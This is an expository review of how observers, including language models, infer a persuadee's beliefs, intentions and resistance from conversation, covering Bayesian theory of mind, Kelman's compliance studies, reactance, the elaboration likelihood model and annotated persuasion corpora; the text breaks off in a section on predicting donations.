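# Inferring what a person is thinking during a persuasive conversation

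## What is being inferred, and how an inference can be checked

A persuader uses communication to try to change what another person, the persuadee, believes, likes or intends to do. The persuader usually has to judge progress from what the persuadee says, which is an imperfect sign of what the persuadee thinks. Social psychologists were running experiments on this difference between what people say and what they think by the early 1950s. Computer scientists have since taken up a version of this problem by testing whether language models, AI systems that learn by predicting text, can infer a persuadee's beliefs, wishes and intentions from a conversation. Whether a good score means that the model has detected a real change of mind depends largely on where the test's correct answers came from.

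Suppose Ruth, who runs a food bank, asks her neighbour Tom to take the Saturday morning shift. He says that Saturday is his day with the children. Ruth tells him that the shift ends at eleven and that two other parents bring theirs along. Tom says, "I'll think about it."

He may be close to agreeing but want to check with his wife first. He may have decided against it the moment Ruth asked, and be looking for a polite way out. Perhaps he is annoyed that she pressed on after he gave a reason. He may want both to help and to keep his Saturdays free, and be putting off the choice. He may doubt that the shift really ends at eleven. Or he may have no view yet and mean exactly what he said.

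Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, classified such non-answers in their rules for a program that plays a persuadee. A persuadee who accepts conditionally is mostly convinced and wants one outside fact confirmed, such as a price quote. A "pending" persuadee is still weighing or objecting. A third category covers conversations that end undecided, either because the discussion has stalled or because the persuadee needs time to think alone. Tom's remark would fit any of these categories, and the third would apply whether he has had enough of Ruth or wants the evening to consider.

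### The states behind the words

Each explanation of Tom's remark refers to a latent state, meaning a belief, attitude, desire, intention or emotion that an observer has to infer because it can't be observed directly. A belief is something a person takes to be true, for instance that the shift ends at eleven. An attitude is how favourably the person regards something, and it may stay the same when beliefs change. Tom may accept everything Ruth tells him about the hours and still like the idea no better. A desire is a want or a goal, and an intention is a course of action the person has decided on. Emotions, such as irritation or guilt, can show in a reply regardless of what the person has decided.

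Resistance is anything a person thinks, says or does to withstand an attempt to persuade them, so it can be entirely silent. It also has different sources, and Liu and colleagues distinguish between firm conviction, a threat to the person's self-image, dislike of pressure, and mixed feelings.

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute states like these to others and to use them to explain, predict or influence what people do. Much of the computer-science work on persuasion organises these states with the belief-desire-intention model, which explains an agent's actions by what it believes, wants and has decided to do. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues give the example of a traveller who misses a train. She can recover because she knows where she is (a belief) and remembers where she wants to get to (a desire, or goal). She also needs intentions,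 which are plans she has committed to and does not reconsider at every small change.

Intention may deserve its own place in the scheme, although on one philosophical view, intending something is just having the right desires and beliefs. *Two Faces of Intention* (Bratman, 1984) rejects that view because intentions must meet a standard of rationality that desires need not. A man who knows he cannot both play basketball and finish a paper today can reasonably want to do both, but he cannot reasonably intend to do both. His intentions have to fit together into a plan that is possible given his beliefs, because they serve to coordinate his conduct over time.

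When Tom tells Ruth "I'd love to help", he expresses a desire, but he may want something else more. "I've told my brother I can't do Saturdays any more" gives her much better evidence of an intention, because it shows that he has started to rearrange his other plans around the shift.

Researchers use terms such as "belief" and "desire" differently, so a model's good score on "belief" in one test is not necessarily evidence about belief as another test defines it. *Think Thrice Before You Speak* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) records a persuadee's "desire" as −1, 0 or 1, for a negative, hesitant or positive attitude to the proposal. In *PersuasiveToM* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a set of test questions about persuasive dialogues, "belief" mostly means what one speaker thinks the other's attitude is. *PerSo* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) has questions about belief, emotion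 and intent, but not desire.

### The inference as a probability

Here z is the persuadee's latent state at turn t, and h is the dialogue history, which is everything both parties have said up to and including the persuadee's latest remark. The observer wants to estimate p(z | h), the probability of each possible state given the conversation.

In Ma and colleagues' account, a persuadee's beliefs give rise to desires, desires to intentions, and intentions to speech. An observer hears only the speech, so has to reason backwards. Their procedure infers the intention from the conversation history, then the desire from the intention, then the belief from both. It settles on one answer at each step, so a mistake about the intention carries over into the inferred desire and belief.

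A probabilistic treatment gives each rival explanation a probability instead of settling on one. The standard version is Bayesian theory of mind, which *Satisficing Mentalizing* (2019) sets out in two steps. First the observer builds a model of how mental states produce actions. Then the observer inverts the model with Bayes' rule, multiplying how likely each state was beforehand (the prior) by how likely that state was to produce the observed action (the likelihood), and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The inversion requires an assumption about how people act, usually that they act rationally, in ways that serve their goals given what they believe. In conversation those goals include staying on good terms, so an observer whose model of Tom left out politeness would take him at his word too often.

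Suppose that just before Tom replies, Ruth thinks there is a 0.3 probability that he is moving toward yes, 0.5 that he is unmoved but polite, and 0.2 that he is irritated. She also has a rough idea of how often a person in each state would say "I'll think about it" at this point. All the numbers here are invented.

| Tom's state | Prior | Likelihood of the sentence | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
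|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving toward yes | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Unmoved but polite | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Irritated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The products add up to 0.29, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior, the probability after hearing the sentence. The probability that Tom is moving has risen from 0.3 to 0.41, which gives Ruth some reason to be encouraged, but polite refusal is still the more likely explanation.

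The direction of the update depends on the setting as much as on the words. A remark raises the probability of a state only when people in that state make it more often than people in general would at that point in the conversation. Here, Tom makes the remark with probability 0.4 if he is moving, against an overall rate of 0.29. If Ruth were Tom's landlady, an unmoved Tom would be more careful and would use the sentence with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3. The overall rate would rise to 0.44, and the probability that he is moving would fall to 0.27, slightly below where it started, so the same remark would be weak evidence against movement. An observer who has only the transcript, and does not know whether Ruth is Tom's landlady, cannot tell which calculation applies.

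More conversation can help. *AutoToM* (2025), which automates this kind of reasoning, uses earlier observations as well as the current one. In the example with the original numbers, Tom might add, "Where would I park?" If people who are moving toward yes ask this 50% of the time, polite refusers 10% of the time and irritated people 5% of the time, the probability that Tom is moving toward yes rises to 0.79. This assumes the two remarks are independent given his state, which real remarks seldom are. A persuader can also seek such evidence by asking a question that people in different states would answer differently.

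Inference is also difficult because behaviour constrains several hidden states jointly, as *Who Knows What* (2026) points out. The division into three categories hides this. Tom might hesitate because he has little wish to help, even though he believes Ruth about the hours, or because he is keen to help but does not believe her. His remark rules out some combinations of desire and belief but does not establish either one, and Ruth would need to reply quite differently in each case.

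The example also shows that accuracy has an upper limit. With the original numbers, an observer who reasons perfectly and must name one state will answer "unmoved but polite" and be right 52 times in 100. If a model scored 95 percent on a test made up of remarks this ambiguous, skill at inferring mental states could not explain the score. Either the model's input would have to contain clues that are missing from the example, or the answers marked correct would have to depend on something easier to infer than the persuadee's actual state.

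### Public compliance and private acceptance

Even if Tom had said yes, his answer would not have shown whether he had changed his mind. Social psychologists distinguish public compliance, where a person goes along outwardly, from private acceptance, where the person's own view changes. *Attitude Change as a Function of Response Restriction* (Kelman, 1953) starts from the familiar observation that some people conform to a group's norms without accepting them, while others conform first and gradually come to believe in them.

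Kelman's experiment, with 246 seventh-grade pupils in New Haven, Connecticut, measured public and private responses separately. A speaker argued for jungle comics and against comics about fantastic heroes such as Superman, which most children preferred. Some classes were told that everyone who agreed with the speaker would get a reward, others were told that only a few would, and a control group had no special incentive to agree. The pupils then wrote short essays giving their own opinion, which served as the public response. The private measure was their ratings of a set of comic stories before the talk and again about a week after it. A different adult ran the rating sessions, and nobody mentioned the talk in them.

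Kelman (2006), in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, recounts that the pupils' essays did not always match the change in their attitude ratings. Pupils with an assured reward agreed with the speaker most often in their essays, but their ratings moved less than those of pupils whose reward was uncertain, so some of them seem to have agreed without believing what they wrote. Other pupils wrote against the speaker but were moved without admitting it. Even in this group, those with the uncertain reward showed the most attitude change. Using the essays alone would have led to wrong inferences about both kinds of pupil.

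Kelman's explanation depends on what a person thinks while writing the sentence the experimenter wants. Two pupils can both write "jungle books are better" while one thinks of arguments for it and the other thinks this is a silly thing to do for a free book. Kelman expected the first kind of thought to help the stated opinion carry over to other situations and the second kind to hinder it.

Kelman (1958) later divided private change further in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, which describes three processes that differ in why a person accepts influence. In compliance, the person wants to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In identification, the person wants to keep up a relationship that forms part of their sense of who they are. In internalization, the new view fits values the person already holds.

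The scheme is useful in practice because it predicts when each kind of change will show. Compliance shows only while the persuader can observe it, identification while the relationship is on the person's mind, and internalized change whenever the relevant values come up. Kelman tested this by playing students one of several recorded interviews about school desegregation, in which the vaguely similar speakers drew their power from control over rewards, attractiveness or credibility. The students then answered one questionnaire that the speaker would supposedly see, one that only reminded them of the speaker, and one where neither applied. The results matched the predictions. So Ruth's presence when Tom answers makes it harder for her to tell whether he has really changed his mind.

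### Where the correct answers come from

To score an inference, a researcher needs a ground truth, the answer that counts as correct. No instrument measures z directly, so every ground truth in this field is a proxy for z.

The easiest substitute for knowing what a person thinks is a label from someone who reads the transcript. Ma and colleagues give their annotators explicit rules for assigning these labels. In the first turn of a dialogue, an expression of uncertainty such as "I am not sure" counts as negative, and a persuadee who says nothing positive alongside it gets the same −1 as one who refuses outright. Such rules make annotators consistent, but annotators can agree about how a remark reads and all be wrong about the person who made it, because the label misses whatever the persuadee kept out of the text. The same limitation applies when a language model does the labelling. Zamani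 and colleagues use one to identify the persuadee's belief, emotion and intent from the persuadee's next reply, which is also something the persuadee chose to say.

Some dialogues have no human persuadee because a language model wrote both sides. The label then comes from the script and can miss things real people do that the script doesn't allow for. Yu and colleagues build on such dialogues, in which the persuadee starts out opposed and ends up agreeing with the proposal or at least considering it. These dialogues leave out people who agree only to end the conversation and then don't follow through. A model can also get some labels right by learning that late turns tend to be favourable.

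A self-report, meaning what a person tells the researcher, but not the conversation partner, about their own beliefs or thoughts, is more direct evidence of what the person is thinking. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), people chatted with an AI system and noted their reasons and reactions where the system could not see them. This privacy matters because, as Kelman's questionnaires showed, a report that the persuader can read may itself be an act of compliance. Even a private report can miss thoughts that the person did not notice, has already revised, or would not admit to a researcher. Asking can also prompt a new thought.

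Finally, what the persuadee later does can be evidence of what they thought. In the online forum that Zamani and colleagues use, people post an opinion and award a mark called a delta to a commenter who has changed their view. Persuadees award the delta themselves, so no annotator has to interpret it. However, the award is a public act on a forum that exists for changing views, and someone whose view changed may not bother to give one. Actions outside a forum take more effort and so tend to be stronger evidence, but they can also mislead. Tom may take the Saturday shift without being persuaded, because Ruth is his landlady. He may also be persuaded and fully intend to come, but stay at home because one of the children is ill.

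## How people resist persuasion, according to psychology

Tom may turn Ruth down because she explained the shift badly or because he is busy, rather than because he is resisting her. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* (Fransen, Smit and Verlegh, 2015) distinguishes outcome resistance, a lack of change, from motivated resistance, in which a person acts to protect an attitude they want to keep. During a conversation, an observer can only look for motivated resistance, because the outcome isn't known yet. Finding it doesn't settle the outcome, because a person can want to oppose an attempt at influence and still give way (Knowles and Linn, 2004, *Resistance and Persuasion*).

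### Motives and strategies

Fransen and colleagues review research from psychology, marketing and health communication and find three motives for resisting persuasion. The first is a threat to freedom. People like to decide for themselves, and may resent pressure even when they agree with the advice. The second is reluctance to change, which is strongest when the belief matters to a person's sense of who they are. The third is concern about deception, which grows when people recognise a sales tactic or have been misled before.

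Fransen and colleagues also sort the ways of resisting into four clusters. The remarks in this table are invented, and the last column is inferred from their descriptions and is not part of their framework.

| Cluster | What the person does | What Tom might say | Trace in speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Stays away from the message or stops paying attention | "Sorry, I have to run." | Often none, or only a change of subject |
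| Contesting | Disputes the content, the speaker or the tactic | "Those shifts never end at eleven." | Clear if he says it aloud, but he can also just think it |
| Empowerment | Strengthens his own view without answering the arguments | "Saturdays are for the children, and my wife agrees." | Clear if he gives his reasons, none if he only reminds himself of them |
| Biased processing | Takes the message in but discounts whatever counts against his view | "I'm sure it works for other parents." | Faint, and it can sound like agreement |

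Contesting the speaker takes less effort than contesting the content, because the listener has to judge only the speaker. Empowerment includes thinking of reasons for one's own view (bolstering), thinking of other people who share it, and telling oneself that nothing will change it. Someone who bolsters may never mention the persuader's arguments, so an observer who looks only for rebuttals will miss this resistance.

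Fransen and colleagues propose that each motive favours certain strategies. Concern about deception should lead to contesting, reluctance to change should lead to empowerment and biased processing, and a threat to freedom should lead to both contesting and empowerment. Any of the three can lead to avoidance. If these links hold, an observer could use a person's strategy to narrow down the motive, but often not to identify it. "You just need to fill the rota" is contesting, and Tom might say it because he suspects Ruth of misleading him or because he feels pushed. Fransen and colleagues knew of no study that had tested the links, and they say that some of the motives had no measure yet. The list of strategies may also be incomplete. *Embodied Resistance to Persuasion in Advertising* criticises this and similar frameworks for leaving out how people resist the pleasant feelings that advertisements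 often evoke.

In *Let Me Think about It*, Valli and Nai (2022) tested whether people who use these strategies are harder to persuade. They asked 528 Americans, recruited online, to rate from 0 to 10 a proposal for parties to nominate women in at least 30 percent of congressional races. Each participant then read a senator's statement opposing their position, answered questions about how they had reacted, and rated the proposal again. About 46 percent did not change their rating, 38 percent moved toward the senator's position, and 16 percent moved away from it.

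Valli and Nai measured eight resistance strategies. Only arguing against the content and suspecting the senator of manipulation predicted less persuasion, while bolstering was weakly associated with more. The average of all eight was a much better predictor. The people who scored lowest on it were predicted to shift 2.67 points toward the senator, and those who scored highest 0.9 points away. Valli and Nai conclude that the overall effort to resist matters more than any single strategy.

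Six of the eight strategies may have contributed very little to the effect of the index. Going from the bottom to the top of the seven-point scale predicts a drop in persuasion of about 2.2 points for arguing against the content and about 1.3 for suspecting manipulation. Together that is 3.5 points, roughly the whole effect of the index. The direction of cause is also unclear, because participants described their reactions after reading the statement. Someone who noticed that their opinion hadn't changed may have concluded that they must have been arguing back.

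### Reactance

Psychologists have studied the threat to freedom more closely than the other motives. In 1966 Jack Brehm gave the name reactance to the motivation to recover a freedom that someone has threatened or taken away. *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* (Reynolds-Tylus, 2019) reviews the theory. According to the theory, when a message seems to make it harder for people to do something they believe they are free to do, they become motivated to restore that freedom. The more the freedom matters to them, the stronger this motivation is. They may restore it directly, by doing what the message discouraged or refusing what it urged, or indirectly, for instance by disparaging the speaker or coming to like the forbidden option more.

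If Ruth tells Tom "You have to do your bit", he may refuse a shift he would otherwise have offered to take. His refusal would be weak evidence of his attitude to the food bank, because he would be objecting to the pressure. In experiments, researchers usually create this pressure by wording a message with "must" and "ought" instead of "perhaps" and "possibly". *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1991 study by Bensley and Wu in which strongly worded messages against drinking increased students' alcohol consumption more than mildly worded ones did.

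Brehm thought that nobody could measure reactance directly. Researchers inferred it from its supposed effects, so it was easy to blame reactance whenever a message failed. In 2005 Dillard and Shen tried to measure it directly in two experiments, one on flossing and one on student drinking. They varied how strongly a message threatened the reader's freedom and compared four accounts of what happens between the threat and the resulting attitude. Reactance might consist of negative thoughts, of anger, of both with separate effects, or of both so closely mixed that their effects cannot be told apart. The last account fitted the data best on both topics, and a 2013 meta-analysis by Rains of 20 studies and 4,942 people also supported it. A group at LMU Munich objects in *The Psychological Reactance Process Model* that this account leaves unclear how the anger and the thoughts affect each other.

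Dillard and Shen measured anger by having people rate how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them feel. To measure thoughts, they had people write down what had gone through their minds while reading. Coders split these notes into single thoughts, removed expressions of feeling and irrelevant remarks, and marked each remaining thought as supportive, neutral or negative.

Trained coders can do parts of this consistently. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, two coders agreed on 95.6 percent of the splits, and their agreement on separating feelings from thoughts was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. Some thoughts are hard to classify, though. Reynolds-Tylus gives the example "Is this claim true?", which could express hostility or curiosity. Some researchers therefore ask participants to classify their own thoughts, but Reynolds-Tylus notes that nobody had systematically checked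 whether this is more valid.

Anger and negative thoughts are not specific to reactance either, since bad grammar in a message can cause both. Researchers therefore also ask whether people felt their freedom was threatened. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* measured this with items such as "The message tried to pressure me". Similarly, if Tom objects irritably, an observer needs some sign that he feels pushed before attributing the objection to reactance.

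Attempts to detect resistance from nonverbal signs have had mixed success. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a method that classed psychotherapy patients as highly reactant when their tone of voice was spiteful, uninhibited and active. The method looked promising at first, but later evidence was mixed. Heart rate has also been of some use. It rises immediately when a person's own freedom is threatened, and after a delay when they see someone else's freedom threatened.

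### When arguments matter

Reactance can make people reject a good argument. People may also accept a proposal without considering the arguments. In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo (1986) set out to explain when arguments matter. They use "elaboration" to mean how carefully a person thinks about information relevant to the issue, from not at all to fully examining every argument.

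The process starts with motivation. People think harder about a message when it affects them personally, and some people enjoy thinking more than others. Even motivated people may be unable to think about a message if they are distracted, know too little about the subject or can't follow it. Tom has a strong reason to think about his Saturdays, but he may be unable to if Ruth catches him while he is getting two children into a car.

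If a person is motivated and able to think carefully about a message, its effect depends on the thoughts they have in response. These depend partly on how good the arguments are and partly on the person's initial attitude. Mostly favourable thoughts move the attitude toward the message and mostly unfavourable ones move it away, if the person remembers the new thoughts or they now come to mind more easily than the old ones. Petty and Cacioppo call this the central route. Careful thought can also be a form of resistance, because a person with something to lose may work hard at finding faults instead of judging the message fairly.

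A person who lacks the motivation or ability to examine the arguments may instead rely on a cue that makes a position seem acceptable, such as the speaker's likeability or expertise, or the number of arguments. Attitude change based on a cue takes the peripheral route. If there is no cue either, the person keeps their original attitude, which would be outcome resistance without any motive to resist.

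So Tom might say yes because he has considered the hours, his children's plans and what the food bank needs, or because he likes Ruth. Both answers can be sincere, so this is not Kelman's distinction between public compliance and private acceptance. Petty and Cacioppo still predict that the considered yes will last longer, hold up better against counterarguments, and better predict what Tom does.

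Their explanation is that a person has to recall what they already know about the subject each time they weigh an argument. Repeated recall strengthens the connections between the attitude and the reasons for it, so both come to mind more easily later. When Tom's brother asks why Tom is giving up his Saturdays, Tom will have an answer. He may also feel more confident because he remembers thinking it through. A person who follows a cue may recall their view of the subject only once, to add that a nice neighbour is in favour.

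The prediction applies when comparing changes of the same size, and it has exceptions. Petty and Cacioppo accept that a cue repeated often enough may also produce a lasting attitude. They add that people who have acted on a shallow preference, such as by buying a product, may start to think seriously about it afterwards. Tom might agree because he likes Ruth, then find his own reasons during his first shift.

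Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) argue that persuasion has one route, not two. They treat a speaker's expertise and the content of an argument as evidence from which a listener can draw a conclusion. If they are right, "she runs the place, so she must know the hours" is not a shallow reason in itself, and an observer should not predict that Tom's agreement will be short-lived just because he mentions Ruth's position. How much thought he gave to the evidence could still matter.

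Valli and Nai's study offers some evidence that thinking makes resistance more effective. Their resistance index predicted less persuasion among people who said they had thought more about the senator's statement. They treat this difference as significant, but its p-value was 0.054, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. People's reports of how much they thought may also be inaccurate.

### What resisting does to certainty

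A persuader can fail to change someone's attitude and still change how sure they are of it. Tormala and Petty showed this in *What Doesn't Kill Me Makes Me Stronger* (2002), and they describe the experiments more fully in a chapter of Knowles and Linn's book. Students read arguments for making comprehensive exams compulsory at their university and listed counterarguments. The researchers told some students that the arguments they had read were the university's strongest and told others that they were weak, although both groups read the same text. A control group learned of the proposal but read an unrelated article.

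| | Control | Told "weak" | Told "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: attitude | 4.82 | 4.91 | 5.03 |
| Experiment 1: certainty | 5.10 | 4.33 | 6.16 |
| Experiment 2: attitude | 4.68 | 4.96 | 4.81 |
| Experiment 2: certainty | 4.83 | 4.78 | 5.39 |
| Experiment 2: correlation of attitude with voting intention | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.89 |

Attitudes did not differ reliably between the groups, so by the usual measure everyone had resisted. But students who believed they had resisted the strongest case were more certain of their attitudes than the others. In the second experiment, their attitudes also matched their voting intentions more closely. In a further experiment, students read a second message with new arguments for the exams, and only those who thought they had resisted a strong first message showed no significant change in attitude.

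Tormala and Petty's explanation is that people draw conclusions from noticing their own resistance. A student who has resisted the best available arguments infers that their own view is probably right, but resisting poor arguments gives them little reason to think so. The students' written objections did not differ between the groups in number, quality or focus, so someone who read only those objections could not have told which students had become more certain of their views.

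Resisting can also weaken an attitude. Tormala and Petty (2003) had students argue against the same proposal, then told them, at random, that a computer had judged their arguments strong or weak compared with those of other students. Attitudes did not change in either group, but students told that their arguments were weak became less certain of theirs. The researchers also asked how many phone calls the students would make to promote the exams. Attitudes correlated with this number at 0.42 among students told that their arguments were strong, but only at 0.16, not distinguishable from zero, among those told that their arguments were weak.

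Ratings of agreement before and after the message would show no change for either group. If Tom refuses today, Ruth will probably find him harder to persuade next week if he is pleased with his reasons, but may find him easier to persuade if he thinks they were a feeble excuse.

Later work narrowed the conditions under which certainty rises. *Source Credibility and Attitude Certainty* reports that it rose only when the message came from an expert, and *Resistance to Persuasion and Attitude Certainty* reports that it rose mainly in people who thought hard about the message. So Tom may gain no confidence from dismissing a remark he barely listened to.

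*A new look at the consequences of attitude certainty (2008)* proposes that certainty amplifies whatever effect an attitude already has, and so does not always make the attitude more durable. If so, a person who becomes more certain of having mixed feelings could become easier to persuade.

Failed resistance can have lasting effects too. Tormala and Petty describe experiments by Rucker and Petty with a message so convincing that people who tried to argue against it changed their minds anyway. These people were more certain of their new attitudes than people who had changed just as much without trying to resist. Someone who agrees after raising many objections could therefore have firmly changed their mind, though an observer might think they agreed reluctantly.

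### Resistance without words

Some resistance happens before a conversation begins. Fransen and colleagues describe shoppers who cross the street so that a salesperson can't approach them. If Tom sees Ruth coming with her clipboard and goes indoors, the conversation never happens, so a collection of persuasive conversations will tend to leave out the people who are best at avoiding them. Experiments have a similar gap. Valli and Nai could not let participants skip the senator's statement, because the later questions depended on it. Instead, they measured which articles participants chose from a list of headlines for and against the proposal. A preference for headlines that matched participants' own views did not reliably predict less persuasion.

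A person who stays in the conversation can still stop listening or silently argue back. Knowles and Linn mention a smirk and an inattentive stare as signs of resistance, but a transcript wouldn't record either. Under the elaboration likelihood model, silence is hard to interpret even for someone in the room. If Tom is quiet because he isn't following, he has nothing new to remember and his attitude should stay the same. If he is quiet because he is finding flaws in Ruth's case, his opposition may be growing. If he is finding that she has a point, he may be moving toward lasting agreement.

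Biased processing is even harder to notice, because the person may openly accept what the persuader says. Fransen and colleagues describe a study by Ahluwalia of voters who were strongly committed to Bill Clinton when they heard about his affair with Monica Lewinsky. These voters came to care less about honesty and morality in a politician and more about intelligence and strong leadership, especially when the news became hard to deny. A supporter could therefore have accepted every fact about the affair and kept much the same opinion of Clinton.

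Ahluwalia also found that when committed people hear bad news about one feature, they don't lower their opinion of the others. A loyal customer who learns that a phone has poor reception thinks less of only the reception, while a less loyal one also starts to doubt the design and durability. If Tom concedes that the shift ends at eleven, Ruth could therefore ask how much the hours matter to him now and whether the rest of the job looks any easier. If he answers that the hours were never really the problem, his concession probably hasn't brought him closer to saying yes.

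## Labelling resistance and intention in transcripts

Researchers working from transcripts of finished conversations can't ask the persuadee further questions. They usually define the things a persuadee might be doing, such as disputing a claim or stalling, and have people label each remark using those definitions. The labels then serve as the ground truth for training and scoring a model.

### A corpus with a private outcome

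Much of this work uses the dialogues that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) collected for *Persuasion for Good*. They paired workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and asked one of each pair, chosen at random, to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children. This produced 1,017 typed dialogues from 1,285 people. Persuaders received tips on strategy, while persuadees knew only that they would be talking about a charity. Before the conversation, everyone filled in questionnaires on their personality, moral concerns, values and decision-making style.

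After the conversation, both people privately entered how much they wanted to give, up to their whole payment, and 545 persuadees (54 percent) gave something. The persuader couldn't see the persuadee's figure, so it should reflect less social pressure than anything said in the chat. It does not show that anyone changed their mind, because the questionnaires did not ask how willing people were to donate before the conversation. Forty-two percent of the persuaders also donated, although nobody was assigned to persuade them. Arguing for the charity may have led some of them to give, but many of the persuadees would probably have given without hearing any arguments.

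### Two schemes for the same refusals

Wang and colleagues labelled 300 of the dialogues, using a broad "negative reaction" label for most kinds of objection by persuadees. In *Understanding User Resistance Strategies in Persuasive Conversations*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2020) divided these objections more finely, using the framework of Fransen and colleagues. They found 447 resistant utterances in 166 of the dialogues. Almost all were of four kinds: avoiding the subject (127), giving more weight to information that fits one's own view (116), asserting that one's mind is made up (114) and disputing the content (84).

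The following year, *RESPER* (Dutt, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) presented a different scheme derived from the same framework. It applied the scheme to 530 of the donation dialogues and to 800 simulated negotiations between a buyer and a seller over an item for sale online. The table gives shares of persuadees' utterances in the donation dialogues.

| Strategy | Origin in the psychology | What the persuadee does | Share |
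|---|---|---|---|
| Source derogation | Contesting | Doubts or attacks the charity | 2.16% |
| Counterargument | Contesting | Refutes a statement, or says others should pay | 2.28% |
| Information inquiry | Contesting, in a mild form | Asks a factual question about the charity | 7.19% |
| Personal choice | Empowerment and biased processing | States a preference, such as volunteering | 2.52% |
| Self-pity | Empowerment | Gives a personal reason for not donating | 1.58% |
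| Self-assertion | Empowerment | Refuses without giving a reason | 0.94% |
| Hesitance | Avoidance | Puts the decision off or is unsure | 1.76% |
| None | | Greets, agrees, compliments or digresses | 81.56% |

Dutt and colleagues adapted several of these categories from the theory to fit what a transcript can show. They merged bolstering one's own attitude with biased processing, because both appear in speech as a personal preference. They left out seeking support from like-minded people, since the participants were strangers talking in pairs. They replaced avoidance with hesitance, because people who have taken on a conversational task seldom walk away from it. They counted questions as resistance because people who know more about a subject resist persuasion better, so a sceptical persuadee may be gathering reasons to refuse. In the negotiations, they used the same label for questions but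 did not treat it as resistance, because a sensible buyer would ask about the goods anyway.

The two schemes label the same corpus differently. Tian and colleagues found no persuadee contesting the source, whereas Dutt and colleagues gave that label to more than 2 percent of persuadees' utterances. Tian and colleagues count "I can't afford much" as self-assertion, but it fits Dutt and colleagues' definition of self-pity. If persuadees produced about half of the utterances, Dutt and colleagues labelled roughly a thousand as resistant, even without counting the questions. That is more than twice as many as Tian and colleagues found, in about half as many dialogues.

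### What agreement measures

Yet both teams reported high agreement between their annotators. Four of the *RESPER* researchers labelled the same three donation dialogues, measured their agreement, discussed the differences, revised the flowchart they were following and repeated the process with three new dialogues. After four rounds and 12 dialogues, they reached a Fleiss kappa of 0.787. For the negotiations, three of them reached 0.790 after five rounds and 24 conversations. They then divided up the remaining conversations, so a single person decided most of the labels in the finished corpus.

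Kappa measures how much annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Correcting for chance agreement matters a great deal when one label dominates. If two annotators assigned the eight labels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, they would both choose "none" for 66.5 percent of utterances (0.8156 squared) and would agree on 67.3 percent overall. A kappa of 0.787 requires agreement on about 93 percent.

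Tian and colleagues' two annotators, both trained in persuasion theory, reached a kappa of 0.806 with the team's own scheme. The annotators within each team therefore applied their rules consistently, but the teams differed over whether anyone in the corpus had attacked the charity's credibility. A high kappa shows that people who have learned the same definitions label remarks in the same way, but it is not evidence that those definitions match differences in what persuadees were thinking.

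### Training a model on the labels

Dutt and colleagues trained a model, also called RESPER, to assign their labels. The early language model BERT turns each word of an utterance into a list of numbers, and a second network reads these lists in both directions and combines them into one for the whole utterance. A third network then goes through the utterances in order, keeping a running summary of the conversation, which the model uses to give each of the eight labels a probability. This third network reads only forwards, so the model can't use a later refusal to label an earlier question.

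The researchers scored the model mainly by macro-F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that were correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it found. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the labels' F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

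This choice matters because a program that marked every utterance "none" would be right 81.56 percent of the time without detecting any resistance. Its F1 would be 0.90 for "none" and zero for the seven strategies, so its macro-F1 would be 0.11. RESPER scored 0.558 on the donation dialogues and 0.662 on the negotiations, where resistance is more common. A version of the model without access to the earlier conversation scored 0.522 on donations, so context helped a little. The model's most frequent mistake was to label resistance as "none".

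The 81.56 percent also includes whatever resistance persuadees kept to themselves. Nearly half of the persuadees in the full corpus gave nothing, though most of what persuadees typed looks cooperative or neutral. Even visible reluctance can be hard to label. In one dialogue that Dutt and colleagues print, "thanks i will definitely check it out" is labelled hesitance, while the same person's later "I will certainly consider it" has no strategy label. Tom's "I'll think about it" could be labelled hesitance or left without a strategy label.

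*RECAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines 13 kinds of resistance to a counsellor's suggestions. One is "reluctance", illustrated by a client who needs to "think it over". Everything else counts as collaboration, including change talk, the counselling term for a client's own arguments for changing. Annotators with master's-level training in psychology labelled 23,930 client messages from a Chinese text counselling service, with a kappa of 0.72, and judged 10,398 of them resistant.

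Li and colleagues trained a small language model on these labels and on the annotators' written reasons for them. It reached an F1 of 91 percent at telling resistance from collaboration and a macro-F1 of 67 percent at identifying the kind of resistance. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were given instructions and examples but not trained on the labels, scored about 81 percent on the first task and 45 percent on the second. Both models date from 2024, so these figures don't show how a current model would do. Part of the gap may also come from the labels, because a model trained on thousands of decisions can learn one group of annotators' conventions as well as the signs of resistance.

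The trained model still mislabelled subtle cases. When a counsellor recommended meditation as a widely endorsed way to relieve stress, one client answered, "Maybe only the methods that suit me will work." The model often labelled remarks like this as collaboration because they contain no open refusal. It also labelled some expressions of hopelessness, such as a client's feeling that life was basically over, as reasoned disagreement.

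Li and colleagues also compared their model's labels with clients' ratings of their working relationship with the counsellor in 793 other counselling sessions. Sessions with more labelled resistance tended to have worse ratings, but the correlation was only −0.22, so the amount of labelled resistance accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the ratings. The labels pick up something that matters to clients, but even perfect labels might not track the ratings much more closely, because a client can be unhappy with a counsellor without resisting, or resist one they like.

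### Do the labels predict donations?

The donation corpus allows a more direct test because labels for what people said can be compared with what they privately chose to do. In Tian and colleagues' data, 37 of the 166 dialogues with labelled resistance (22 percent) ended in a donation. Their figures imply a rate of 60 percent for the other 851 dialogues.

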